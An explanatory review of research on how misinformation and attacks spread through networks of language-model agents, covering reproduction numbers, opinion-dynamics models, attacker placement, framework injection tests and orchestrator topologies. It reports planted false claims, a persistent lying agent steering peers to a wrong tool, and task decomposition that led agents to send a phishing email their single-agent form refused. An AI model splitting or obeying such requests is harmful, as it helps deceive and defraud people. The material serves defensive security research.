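| 1/6 | 50 | 16 to 31, the maximum for 32 agents |
| 1/3 | 25 | 16 to 24 |
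| 2/3 | 12.5 | None |

Rearranging the links cannot make the last case safe. A network's spectral radius is at least its average degree, which is at least its lowest degree. So if every agent has at least 16 links, the spectral radius is at least 16, and the reproduction number is at least 2/3 × 0.12 × 16 = 1.28. The same argument shows that equal degrees are best where a safe network exists, because giving one agent extra links raises the growth rate without making the least connected agent more accurate.

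More accurate agents can restore a workable range of degrees. If each agent were 80% accurate alone, four links each would be enough to reach 90%, and degrees 4 to 12 would still work even at a susceptibility of 2/3. Improving the agents might therefore improve safety more than adjusting the links, particularly since more accurate agents may also be harder to persuade.

Large outbreaks can occur even when the reproduction number is below 1. Niu and colleagues simulated the spread process 21,000 times on 32-agent networks in which every agent had the same number of links. They counted an outbreak when at least seven agents asserted the claim at some point. With a susceptibility of 1/3, outbreaks occurred in 4.6% of runs at 16 links per agent, where the reproduction number was 0.64, and in 19.6% at 30 links, where it was 1.20. With a susceptibility of 2/3, the figures were 26.6% and 58.4%.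 Because the risk rises gradually with density, an operator who cannot tolerate an outbreak in one run out of twenty would need to keep the reproduction number well below 1.

### When agents make the same mistakes

The majority-vote calculation assumes that agents err independently. If they all run on the same model and read the same evidence, they will often be wrong together, and 17 answers may provide little more information than one.

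Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 language models. The models checked factual claims, mathematical solutions, computer programs and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. For each pair of voters, Li and Hai estimated a latent correlation, the share of the variation in their underlying judgements that comes from a common source. When one model voted repeatedly on the same item, the median latent correlation between its votes was 1.00 and the mean was 0.84. Taking a majority of three such votes barely reduced the error.

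Their formula also gives the error that remains in a majority vote of infinitely many voters. If each voter is right with probability *p* and the latent correlation is *r*, the remaining error is Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*)/√*r*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the 32-agent example, *p* is 0.65, so Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 0.385. To reduce the error to 10%, 0.385/√*r* must be at least 1.28, so *r* must be about 0.09 or less. In Li and Hai's data, the latent correlation between open models from different families averaged around 0.6. At that level, the vote's accuracy could not exceed about 69%, however many links the agents had.

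A second measure gives a similar picture. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models judge which of two responses was better, and recorded whether each judge was right or wrong. Their main group used five open models with two prompts each, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

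*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × correlation).

Ten judges were therefore worth about 3.5 independent ones. If the same correlation held in the 32-agent network, the 17 answers at degree 16 would be worth about 3.9 independent answers, and all 32 answers on a complete graph about 4.3. This conversion describes how much the average vote fluctuates, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict the accuracy of a majority decision. It still shows how quickly the benefit of extra links can shrink, since moving from 16 links per agent to 31 would add little evidence but nearly double the reproduction number.

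Using models from different companies may not solve this. In the same study, GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error correlation of 0.56 on 400 pairs, which made the three judges equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Across all the frontier models tested, errors were about as correlated between models from different companies as between models from the same company. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), however, found higher correlations between models from the same developer. It also found higher correlations between models that were individually accurate, so the benefit of mixing companies may be smaller for the best models.

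Mixing strong and weak models made their errors more independent but did not necessarily make their vote more accurate. A panel of six frontier models and five small open models was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges and reached 91.5% accuracy. A panel of only three frontier models, each from a different company, reached 93.3%.

In all these tests the judges saw the same material. If agents have searched different documents or run different checks, their errors should be more independent, so extra links between them are more likely to help. Even then, Niu and colleagues' calculation counts each neighbour's first answer once, but in a real discussion the second round of answers already reflects the first.

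### When a sender has limited influence

So far, each new link has added as much exposure as the existing ones. Niu and colleagues also consider a sender that divides a fixed total influence equally among its recipients. Density then has no effect on whether a claim starts to multiply.

The proof is short. Call the sender's total influence *b*, its number of recipients *d* and each recipient's susceptibility *q*.

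1. Each recipient receives *b*/*d* of the influence.
2. Each recipient therefore produces *qb*/*d* new infectious agents on average.
3. With *d* recipients, the total is *d* × *qb*/*d* = *qb*. The number of recipients has cancelled out.
4. Every infectious agent is replaced by *qb* new ones on average, wherever it sits in the network, so the whole infection grows or shrinks by a factor of *qb* in each generation.

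The reproduction number is thus *qb* for any network shape, including a ring, a star or a complete graph. The proof requires that every agent has at least one recipient, that all agents are equally susceptible and that almost none are infected yet.

In a six-agent star with fixed exposure per link, the centre sends five full-strength messages, which gives the star its spectral radius of 2.24. With a fixed budget, the centre sends five messages at one-fifth strength, and each outer agent sends the centre one at full strength. The centre still reaches everyone, but it no longer produces more converts than any other agent.

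Density can still affect how far a claim eventually spreads. In the simulations with a fixed budget and a susceptibility of 2/3, the reproduction number was 1.2 at every degree, but the share of runs with an outbreak ranged from 15.8% to 28.2%. The theorem covers only the first few generations, before infectious agents begin sending messages to neighbours that already hold the claim.

The theorem also covers only the spread of the false claim. A sender that divides its influence among more recipients presumably weakens its corrections too, but the majority-vote calculation gives every neighbour's answer full weight. The theorem therefore doesn't show that dense networks have no downside under a fixed budget, since the benefit of the extra links might shrink as well.

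The contrast between the two assumptions comes from research on disease. In *Discrete-time Markov chain approach to contact-based disease spreading in complex networks*, Gómez, Arenas and colleagues (2009) showed that the epidemic threshold does not depend on the network if each infected node contacts one neighbour per step, but that the spectral radius sets the threshold if each contacts all its neighbours. Their model also covers cases in between, where a node makes a fixed number of contacts at random and may pick the same neighbour twice. With three contacts per step, a node reaches an average of 1.75 different neighbours if it has two, 2.44 if it has five and 2.90 if it has 31. Extra links therefore matter at first, but hardly at all once an agent has many more neighbours than messages to send.

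### Broadcasts, direct messages and shared memory

For broadcasts, it is usually better to assume that exposure per link stays fixed as the sender gains recipients, because copying a text to another agent does not weaken the other copies. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, describe two widely used frameworks that work this way. AutoGen's group chat shows every message to all participants, and CAMEL's agents share one running dialogue.

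If an agent can write to only one colleague per turn, the number of direct messages it sends is roughly fixed, however many links it has. A cap on each agent's outgoing messages would therefore limit the early spread of malicious information even in a dense network, although it would also slow corrections. If an agent can send the same message to everyone in one turn, direct messages work like a broadcast.

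At best, shared memory fits the per-link assumption, because agents can keep reading a single false entry after the agent that wrote it has stopped writing or even reversed its position.

Even when a sender's influence is not limited, an agent that receives four messages might give each less weight than an agent that receives one. If each agent divides a fixed amount of attention equally among its neighbours, the spectral radius again stops depending on density, for much the same reason as when senders have limited influence. A hub would still be a dangerous starting point, because neighbours with no other contacts would give it their full attention.

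Measurements by Xie and colleagues suggest that real agents fall between the two assumptions. They gave one of five agents a random codeword and recorded which agents repeated it over five rounds, with 20 trials per network. They estimated that the chance of one infected neighbour passing the codeword to an agent in a single round was 0.92 on a one-way chain, 0.67 on a star and 0.37 on a complete graph.

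An infected agent on the complete graph has four recipients, so its total influence was about 4 × 0.37 = 1.48, compared with 0.92 for an agent on the chain with one recipient. The agent on the complete graph would have had a total of 3.68 if the chance per link had stayed at 0.92, and 0.92 if a fixed total had been split among its recipients. Multiplying each network's chance per link by its spectral radius gives 1.34 for the star and 1.48 for the complete graph, a much smaller difference than their links alone would suggest.

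These estimates come from small samples and from tests with a meaningless codeword, which agents can't evaluate as they could a claim. The software also matters. When Xie and colleagues fitted the same model to attacks on working frameworks, the estimated chance of spread per link was 0.22 in CrewAI and 0.47 in LangGraph, although both route messages through a central manager. Frameworks with the same nominal topology can evidently differ as much as different topologies do.

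### Adding links between six copies of one model

Niu and colleagues tested the per-link assumption in a controlled experiment with grok-4.3. They started with a ring of six agents, added links until every agent had four neighbours, and then added more to connect every pair. The 36 tasks were made-up problems with two possible answers, so the model could not rely on memorised facts.

Every agent had a private source that gave the right answer, with a stated reliability of 0.74, 0.78, 0.80, 0.82, 0.86 or 0.90. The planted wrong answer reached the neighbours with a stated reliability of 0.80. The researchers rotated the starting agent and the reliabilities across the tasks so that no position had a consistent advantage.

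| Links per agent | Immediate converts, 36 tasks | Share of exposed neighbours converted | Other agents converted in full runs, 12 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 1/3 | 20% |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1/3 | 33% |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1/3 | 33% |

The number of immediate converts rose in proportion to the number of links. The complete graph had more immediate converts than the ring in 24 of the 36 tasks and fewer in none.

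However, the constant conversion rate comes from the design. In all 420 decisions, the model followed the more reliable source and answered that it was unsure when the sources were equally reliable, so only the two agents with the weakest sources could be converted. Each immediate neighbour also read exactly one false report on every network, so the first step could not show whether influence weakens as messages accumulate.

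In the full runs, the ring protected some agents because neighbours with stronger sources stopped the claim from reaching them. The gain from the ring to the middle network came from four of the twelve tasks, while the other eight showed no change.

Only converted agents sent messages after the first step, so agents that rejected the claim never used their links to pass on a correction. The experiment confirms that more links produce more exposures when every link carries a full-strength message, but it can't show whether a dense network would do worse overall if its agents also corrected one another.

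### Rings, complete graphs and hubs under attack

In *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Jamshidi (2026) had six agents exchange full answers and revise them. Two agents used GPT-5.3, two used DeepSeek-V4-Pro and two used Qwen3.8-Max. They answered 1,317 factual questions over five rounds, and Jamshidi ran each configuration 100 times. The attacks included false claims planted through one or two agents and a corrupted fact-checker. The figures below are for systems under attack with no defence.

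| Network | Accuracy | False claims | Growth in false claims, round 1 to 5 | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 84.2% | 9.1% | ×1.18 | 0.86 |
| Complete graph | 80.8% | 12.6% | ×1.37 | 1.13 |
| Scale-free | 79.5% | 13.9% | ×1.45 | 1.21 |

The ring did best on every measure and the scale-free network worst. Six agents are far too few to establish a power law, so "scale-free" here can only mean a small network with one or two better-connected agents. The number of links alone cannot explain why that network did slightly worse than the complete graph, which by definition has at least as many links.

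Jamshidi calculates the reproduction number by summing each agent's chances of adopting a claim from each neighbour, then averaging those sums over all agents. This differs from the number Niu and colleagues use, and it can understate early growth in a network with hubs. A six-agent star, for example, has an average degree of 1.67 but a spectral radius of 2.24. The scale-free network may therefore be further above the ring than the table suggests.

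Dividing the reproduction number by the number of links per agent also suggests that each link has less influence in dense networks. Assuming the ring's agents hear from both neighbours, the average chance of adoption per link is 0.43, compared with 0.23 on the complete graph, where each agent hears from five others. The complete graph has two and a half times as many links, but its reproduction number is only about 31% higher. This agrees with the codeword experiment, although Jamshidi derives the reproduction number from modelled adoption chances rather than by counting each agent's converts.

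False claims increased on the ring even though its reproduction number was below 1. A number below 1 means only that each existing error eventually dies out. If agents or an attacker keep adding new errors, the total can still grow until errors die out as fast as they are added. Keeping the number below 1 therefore limits the damage from a persistent attacker but does not prevent it.

Mixing models gave little protection here either. The reproduction number was 1.22 for six copies of GPT-5.3, 1.01 for Qwen3.8-Max and 0.92 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The mixed team's was 1.08, close to the three models' average of 1.05. Replacing the weakest model would have helped more than mixing models, at least on these questions.

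Longer discussions did not correct the errors. With no defence, the share of false claims rose from 8.2% in one-round runs to 16.1% in ten-round runs, and accuracy fell from 86.4% to 76.2%.

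## How much does it matter which agent is compromised?

In a star, the attacker's position matters a lot. In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), one persistent liar among six agents overturned 65% of the others' correct answers when placed at the hub and 24% when placed at an outer node. In a complete graph, where all positions are equivalent, it overturned 33%. The gap between hub and outer node depends on how readily honest agents give up their own views and how much they trust the attacker. A simple model of opinion change shows how these factors combine with the network's links.

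### The Friedkin–Johnsen model

The sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published the model in 1990 to describe how people in a group influence one another. Abedini and colleagues apply it to AI agents. An agent's belief in a claim is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In each round, the agent mixes its prior, which is the belief it held before any discussion, with its belief from the previous round and the average belief of its neighbours:

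new belief = γ × prior + (1 − γ) × [α × last belief + (1 − α) × neighbours' average]

The average gives more weight to neighbours that the agent trusts more. The number γ is the agent's stubbornness, the weight its prior gets in every update. An agent with γ = 1 always keeps its prior, so it is a committed agent. An agent with γ = 0 is not pulled back to its prior, although a high α can make it slow to change.

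Suppose an honest agent has a prior of 0, a stubbornness of 0.2 and an α of 0. If its neighbours' average belief in a false claim is 0.5, its own belief becomes 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. According to *Intransigence or compromise* (2026), a paper on opinion dynamics and voting, such a process settles down if every agent can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one has some stubbornness. Each agent's final belief is then a weighted average of the group's initial beliefs.

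### Why one fully stubborn agent wins when nobody else is stubborn

Suppose the attacker holds its belief at 1 and every other agent has a stubbornness of 0. In any connected network with two-way links, all the others eventually reach 1 too. The argument takes four steps:

1. Once beliefs have settled, each honest agent's belief equals the average of its neighbours' beliefs.
2. Take the honest agent with the lowest belief. None of its neighbours can be lower, so they must all have exactly the same belief, or the average would be higher.
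3. The same reasoning applies to those neighbours, then to their neighbours, and so on through the network.
4. This chain of equal beliefs eventually reaches the attacker, whose belief is 1. The lowest belief is therefore 1, and so is everyone else's.

To spread its belief, the attacker needs only some trust from at least one neighbour, not special competence or a large share of trust. But the topology affects how long the spread takes. With six agents, equal trust and α = 0, honest agents that start at 0 reach 1 after one round if the attacker is at the hub of a star. After ten rounds, their mean belief is 0.89 in a complete graph, 0.67 if the attacker is at the edge of a star, and 0.44 if it is at the end of a two-way chain. These figures are new calculations from the update rule, not results from the paper. If a discussion stops after a few rounds, a badly placed attacker may not have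 time to persuade the other agents.

### A worked example with six agents

When honest agents have some stubbornness, the attacker's position affects their final beliefs as well as how quickly they reach them. The example below is also a new calculation. The attacker's belief stays at 1. The five honest agents each have a prior of 0, a stubbornness of 0.2, no weight on their last belief and equal trust in all their neighbours. Each honest agent's final belief is therefore 0.8 times the average of its neighbours' final beliefs.

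**Hub of a star.** The outer agents hear only the attacker, so each settles at 0.8 × 1 = 0.80.

In the complete graph, each honest agent hears the attacker and four honest agents. If the honest agents share a belief *x*, then *x* = 0.8 × (1 + 4*x*)/5, so *x* = 0.16/0.36, or about 0.44.

**Edge of a star.** If the hub's belief is *c*, each of the four honest outer agents settles at 0.8*c*, because it hears only the hub. The hub hears them and the attacker, so *c* = 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.8*c*)/5. The hub therefore settles at about 0.33 and each honest outer agent at about 0.26, and the mean across the five honest agents is about 0.28.

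When the attacker is at one end of a two-way chain, the honest agents' beliefs are easiest to calculate from the other end. The last agent's belief is 0.8 times that of the agent before it, so if the last agent's belief is *a*, the one before it has a belief of 1.25*a*. Every other honest agent's belief is 0.4 times the sum of its two neighbours' beliefs. This gives 2.125*a*, 4.0625*a* and 8.03125*a* for the next three agents towards the attacker, and 16.015625*a* for the attacker. The attacker's belief is 1, so *a* is about 0.062. Starting next to the attacker, the five honest agents' beliefs are 0.50, 0.25, 0.13, 0.08 and 0.06, and their mean is 0.21.

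The update rule leaves these values unchanged. Abedini and colleagues' general solutions for stars and complete graphs also give the first three results. The next table adds other positions under the same assumptions.

| Attacker's position | Mean belief among the other five |
|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.80 |
| Hub of a wheel | 0.57 |
| Head of a one-way chain | 0.54 |
| Complete graph | 0.44 |
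| Third agent in a two-way chain | 0.43 |
| Ring | 0.38 |
| Edge of a star | 0.28 |
| End of a two-way chain | 0.21 |

Moving the attacker from the end of a two-way chain to the third position doubles its influence and makes it almost as damaging as an attacker in a complete graph, which has three times as many links. Making the chain one-way has an even larger effect, because the false belief then loses only a fifth of its strength at each step. This supports the earlier explanation of why two-way chains did well in one experiment and one-way chains did badly in others.

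The model gives 0.45 when the attacker is at the root of the six-agent tree that Yu and colleagues used. Its ranking of their five networks therefore matches the ranking by accuracy loss on factual statements, except for the ring and the complete graph, whose losses differed by less than a point. The model does not explain why moving the attacker made so little difference on their commonsense questions.

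### Attacks from the hub, the edge and a complete graph

Abedini and colleagues tested the predictions with six models. The agents answered 100 commonsense questions and 100 questions about which software tool suits a request, each with five possible answers. Each agent first answered alone, then exchanged reasons with its neighbours for ten rounds, reporting a probability for every option each time. The attacker had to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer as its own view. The researchers counted only questions that all the honest agents got right when no attacker was present. They recorded how often an honest agent that began with the right answer ended with a wrong one.

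The table averages these rates for teams of six over both tasks and four sets of personality instructions for the honest agents.

| Model | Star, attacker at hub | Complete graph | Star, attacker at edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 66% | 43% |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82% | 67% | 59% |
| Qwen3-235B | 68% | 20% | 17% |
| GPT-5 mini | 65% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 9% | 8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33% | 24% | 13% |

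All six models follow the predicted order. Attacking the star's hub did more damage than attacking the complete graph in 47 of the 48 combinations of model, task and instructions. The complete graph did worse than the star attacked at its edge in 37 combinations, better in eight and equally well in three.

The choice of model matters about as much as position. An attacker at the edge of a star network of Ministral agents did about as much damage as one at the hub of a star network of GPT-OSS agents. Position matters far more for some models than for others. The gap between hub and edge was 60 percentage points for GPT-5 mini and 20 for MiniMax-M2.5.

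The model can also reproduce how beliefs changed from round to round. When Abedini and colleagues fitted it to all ten rounds, it explained 85% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model and task. When they fitted it to the first seven rounds and predicted the last three, it explained 77% to 97%. This is a weaker test than it sounds, because beliefs usually settled in fewer than ten rounds, and settled beliefs are easy to predict. The order of the three attacks is better evidence, because it follows from the theory without any fitting.

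In one recorded case, an attacker at the edge of a star network still misled every other agent. A user wanted to send a text message, and all five honest Gemini agents at first correctly chose a tool called SMS_v2. The attacker argued that the obvious name was a trap and that the right tool was petFood. The hub switched to petFood after one round, the other honest agents had switched after two, and all of them kept that choice until the end.

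The hub was the first agent to change its choice, and it had put 80% of its belief on petFood after hearing the attacker's argument once. If it had trusted its five neighbours equally, the attacker could have contributed at most 20 percentage points of that, and the other four neighbours all still preferred the right tool. The hub must therefore have given the attacker's argument far more weight than theirs. In the worked example, increasing an edge attacker's share of the hub's trust from a fifth to a half raises the mean belief from 0.28 to 0.49, which is more than an equally trusted attacker achieves in a complete graph.

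Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found, in *Persuasion from Within*, that position matters more than the number of links. They had honest agents try to agree on a number while one agent tried to stop them, and compared attacker positions in rings, paths, stars and complete graphs. The attacker did not reduce agreement when it was at the end of a path, or at the edge of a star whose hub was a stubborn honest agent.

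Neither of these studies measured how influence declines with distance along a chain. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the closest evidence in *Topology Matters*, though they measured leaks of private data, not the spread of falsehoods. They gave one agent a document containing personal details and counted how many of them an attacker elsewhere in the network could recover. With six Llama-3.1-70B agents in a two-way chain and the document at one end, the attacker recovered 21.8% of the details from one step away, 13.5% from two, 6.4% from three, 3.5% from four and 1.3% from five. In a star, it recovered 26% to 31% when either the attacker or its target was the hub, and 13% when both were at the edge. Complete graphs leaked the most on average for this model and DeepSeek-V3.1, but an attacker next to its target recovered about as much in a chain as in a complete graph, so distance probably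 explains most of the difference between networks. The pattern was much weaker for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which leaked little in any network. These rates can't predict how often agents would believe a lie, because a leak depends on agents repeating details they should withhold.

### Team size, stubbornness and trust

Adding honest agents helps much more when the attacker is not at the hub. If the team in the worked example grows from 6 agents to 100, the mean belief falls from 0.44 to 0.04 in the complete graph and from 0.28 to 0.02 with the attacker at the edge of a star. With the attacker at the hub, the mean stays at 0.80 because each outer agent still receives messages only from the attacker.

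When Abedini and colleagues increased the team from four agents to eight, attacks generally succeeded less often. The drop was largest in the complete graph and when the attacker was at the edge. Attacks from the hub also succeeded somewhat less often, which the theory does not predict when the success rate counts only honest agents.

A larger team helps only if trust is spread evenly. If the attacker is persuasive enough to keep a fifth of each neighbour's trust however many agents join, the mean belief in the complete graph stays at 0.44. When the attacker is at the edge of a star, the mean belief falls only slightly as the team grows, to 0.26 in a very large team.

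Stubbornness in honest agents limits an attacker's influence at every position, but they need to be much more stubborn to resist an attacker at the hub. According to the paper's formulas, the attacker's opening belief accounts for more than half of a six-agent team's final average unless the honest agents' stubbornness is at least 0.60 against a hub attacker, 0.23 in a complete graph and 0.13 against an edge attacker. In the experiments, the researchers made honest agents more stubborn by instructing them to be moderately rather than very agreeable. This reduced the success rate of hub attacks from 80% to 51%, of attacks on the complete graph from 38% to 27%, and of edge attacks from 31% to 17%.

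In a star, making only the hub more stubborn may be enough. In the worked example, when the attacker is an outer agent, raising the hub's stubbornness from 0.2 to 0.5 reduces the mean belief from 0.28 to 0.12. Raising it in all four honest outer agents instead reduces the mean to 0.14. But a stubborn agent also resists correction when its own first answer is wrong, and if that agent is the hub, its mistake reaches everyone.

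Abedini and colleagues also tried to reduce trust in the attacker directly. They asked every agent ten questions with known answers, then labelled its later messages with a trust score based on its accuracy. For GPT-OSS-120B, this reduced the attacker's average success rate across the three positions from 9% to 2%. But an attacker that answered the ten questions honestly and then began lying succeeded 95% of the time. That average requires a success rate above 80% even from the worst position, so a trusted agent at the edge can evidently do almost as much damage as one at the hub. Continuing to update the scores on a random fifth of questions brought the rate down to 15%, still above the 9% with no defence.

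### What the model leaves out

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, more agreeable agents are always easier to mislead. Three of the six language models didn't follow this pattern in the complete graph, although the difference was tiny for Ministral-3-14B. Very agreeable GPT-5 mini agents gave in 2.5% of the time, compared with 15.5% for moderately agreeable ones, and GPT-OSS-120B showed the same trend. This is probably because the instructions for very agreeable agents told them to shift further when several peers agreed. In a complete graph, most of an honest agent's peers are honest, so following the majority protects it. When the attacker is at the hub of a star, the outer agents hear only from the attacker, and very agreeable GPT-OSS-120B agents gave in 95% of the time. A model that simply averages neighbours' beliefs can't capture this difference.

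The model also leaves out opinions that agents share because of their training. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, had Qwen, Llama and Gemma agents debate contested topics and found that their opinions drifted toward a position that depended on the language model and the topic. Adding this drift to standard opinion models reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. In the worked example, a drift toward the truth would act like extra stubbornness. A drift toward the falsehood would help the attacker at every agent, so the attacker's position in the network would matter less.

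Averaging also keeps every belief between the lowest and highest initial beliefs. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026), a critique of averaging models, points out that they therefore cannot describe discussions in which agents become more confident than any of them was at the start. Abedini and colleagues' attackers usually start out certain, so this limit probably affects their results less than it would a study of honest mistakes.

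Finally, the worked example assumes fixed trust, but an agent that persuades others on one question may not persuade them on the next. *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts* (2026), which builds on the same model, lets each agent's share of the final answer change with the question. If influence varies this way, a network diagram can show which agents an attacker can reach, but not how much the attacker will influence them on a given question.

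### Where an error enters a working framework

Xie and colleagues measured the effect of an agent's position in six existing agent frameworks, whose agents had roles such as manager, programmer and reviewer. In the first test, they put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the entry agent, which acts first, and tracked how many agents came to rely on it.

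| Framework | Topology | Agents | Final share of agents infected |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

Here a mesh is a shared conversation that every agent can read. The notice spread along the chains one agent at a time, but it reached most of LangGraph's agents by the second message and saturated the meshes by the third. A reviewer on the team did not reliably stop it. These near-identical totals are weak evidence about which topology is safest, because the notice started upstream of every agent in the chains, was visible to every agent in the meshes and presumably started at the hub in the stars. It also arrived as a standing instruction, which an agent has more reason to accept than another agent's claim.

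In the second test, Xie and colleagues varied where the notice started in the two star frameworks. It infected 100% of agents in both when it started from the manager, but 15.9% in CrewAI and 9.7% in LangGraph when it started from a worker. This gap is much wider than in Abedini's experiments and is consistent with the finding by Chataigner and colleagues that one false answer at a star's centre did more damage than four at its edge.

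The managers may not have recognised the error, even though the figures for workers are low. In a team of four, one infected worker is already 25% of the team. If the rate is the share of agents infected, as in the first test, then in many runs even the worker that received the notice never passed it on. In LangGraph, the supervisor chooses which worker acts next, so the team is protected from a compromised worker until the supervisor needs it, which may never happen.

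The difference between CrewAI and LangGraph also appeared in a third test, in which Xie and colleagues inserted false claims through ordinary messages and checked whether the final product contained them. A bare claim reached the final product at most 12% of the time in either star framework. When the message presented the claim as company policy or an urgent security matter, the claim reached the final product 98% to 100% of the time in LangGraph, but only 32% to 52% in CrewAI. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how each framework coordinates its agents and routes their messages.

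## Does an orchestrator stop harmful instructions or pass them on?

An orchestrator, a hub that also assigns tasks to other agents and collects their results, can do either. It stops a harmful request if it recognises the harm before assigning any work. Once it has split the request into small steps, the agents that carry them out often see no reason to refuse. Abedini and colleagues found that a hub strongly influences what its neighbours believe, but an agent can carry out an instruction without changing its beliefs.

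An orchestrator can stop harmful instructions because it usually reads the whole request before any other agent acts, so one refusal can protect the entire team. It can also spread them, since the other agents do what it tells them and a harmful task may look harmless when split into pieces.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. A user asked for an email that impersonated a vendor to extract confidential project details from a manager. A single agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o refused. The researchers then made GPT-4o the orchestrator of four browser specialists. The orchestrator told one specialist to fill in the address, subject and message, and another to click "Send". No agent refused, and the email went out.

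### Star, chain and mesh in three environments

Hagag and colleagues gave teams of agents 100 harmful tasks in a web browser, 160 requests for malicious code and 44 harmful tasks on a desktop computer. They kept the tasks and scoring fixed and changed only the team. The 13 configurations were a single agent, six stars with different divisions of labour, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents could see more of their own or one another's past work.

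Each run had one of four outcomes. In a planning refusal, the system refused before it started work. In an execution refusal, an agent refused after another had delegated work to it. If no agent refused in time, the agents either took some harmful action without finishing or completed the harmful task.

The topology comparison used the same four specialist roles in a star, a chain and a mesh. In the star, an orchestrator gave every instruction and the specialists could not contact each other. The chain and mesh had no orchestrator. In the chain, each specialist passed its output to the next in a fixed order, while in the mesh any specialist could delegate to any other. The prompts contained no safety instructions, so every refusal came from the model's training.

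The table gives the share of harmful tasks that GPT-4o agents completed.

| Team | Browser | Coding | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 10% | 9.4% | 4.5% |
| Star | 31% | 17.5% | 9.1% |
| Chain | 16% | 42.5% | 15.9% |
| Mesh | 7% | 20.6% | 13.6% |

The star was clearly the worst in the browser, and the chain was clearly the worst at coding. Most of the other gaps are too small to interpret. On the desktop, the star completed four tasks, the chain seven, the mesh six and the single agent two. A spot check found errors in 7% of the scores examined. The researchers corrected those, but the unchecked scores probably have a similar error rate.

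The mesh completed few harmful tasks in the browser, but it also completed only 81% of ordinary tasks, compared with 93% for the single agent and 98% for the star. This shortfall may be avoidable, because when the mesh's agents could see one another's full history, they completed 98% of ordinary tasks and still only 8% of harmful ones.

### Why the riskiest topology changes

Hagag and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to which agents see the full task. GPT-4o's refusal rates show where each team's defences failed.

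| Team | Browser: planning | Browser: execution | Coding: planning | Coding: execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 1% | 84.4% | 2.5% |
| Star | 45% | 2% | 25.6% | 31.9% |
| Chain | 53% | 6% | 8.1% | 26.2% |
| Mesh | 78% | 4% | 33.1% | 26.9% |

In the star, a specialist starts afresh with each instruction and sees only what the orchestrator includes. An instruction to fill in a box on a web page gives it little reason to refuse, which fits the 2% execution refusal rate in the browser. Specialists refused much more often in coding tasks, where a single part of the task can still look harmful. For example, a specialist that must write a function for flooding a network with traffic can recognise the problem.

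According to Hagag and colleagues, agents in the mesh can see the goal and refuse independently. In the coding chain, the first specialist turns the request into a design, the second turns the design into code, and the others review and test it. The researchers suggest that this process looks like normal engineering, so a harmful request reaches the later agents as an ordinary specification.

Hidden information is a plausible but incomplete explanation. The star's orchestrator reads the same request as the single agent, yet planning refusals in the browser fell from 75% to 45%. Managing a team of specialists seems to have made GPT-4o itself less likely to refuse.

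The other stars support this reading. When the orchestrator had just one executor, which could take any browser action, planning refusals were 82% to 94% and the team completed 3% to 5% of harmful tasks, fewer than the single agent. With two specialists, planning refusals fell to 40% and completions rose to 38%. In one of the single-executor versions, the executor also received one action at a time, so small steps alone don't explain the difference. The prompts may have contributed, because the specialists' orchestrator was told to choose an agent and give it a specific command, while the single agent had an explicit way to write to the user, which it used to refuse.

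In the coding tests, though, an orchestrator with a single executor was a poor filter. Completions rose from 9.4% with a single agent to between 14% and 25%.

If specialists comply because they can't see the purpose of their work, using shared memory to show them the whole team's actions and reasoning should make them refuse more often. In the browser star, execution refusals stayed at 2% with shared memory, and completions rose from 31% to 33%. Completions fell from 20.6% to 15.0% in the coding mesh but rose from 17.5% to 23.8% in the coding star. Seeing more of the task evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will judge whether it is harmful.

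### Splitting a task can hide its purpose

In *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of splitting a task into subtasks from the effect of having several agents. In their tests, the user asks for something ordinary, and the danger comes from what the agent finds or does while carrying out the request, such as opening a phishing site or running a malicious attachment. They studied CoAct-1, in which an orchestrator writes subtasks and a second agent operates the screen.

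Claude 4.5 Sonnet, working alone, attempted 43 tasks from either the user's original request or the complete list of subtasks that CoAct-1's orchestrator had written for that request. Outcomes were harmful 27.9% of the time with the original request and 79.1% with the subtask list. Since a single agent did the work in both cases, the change in instructions was enough to produce the difference.

The researchers also asked Claude to infer the user's goal from the subtasks and the opening screenshot. When they used this inferred goal as the request, the rate of harmful outcomes reached 86.1%. Combining the subtasks did not restore whatever had prompted the earlier refusals, which may help explain why shared memory had so little effect in the browser star.

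The effect is probably smaller on typical tasks, because Ding and colleagues chose these 43 tasks on the basis that Claude had refused them when working alone and the team had not. Across all 300 tasks, Claude caused harm in at least one of three attempts on 73.0% of tasks when working alone and 92.7% when operating the screen for a GPT-5 orchestrator.

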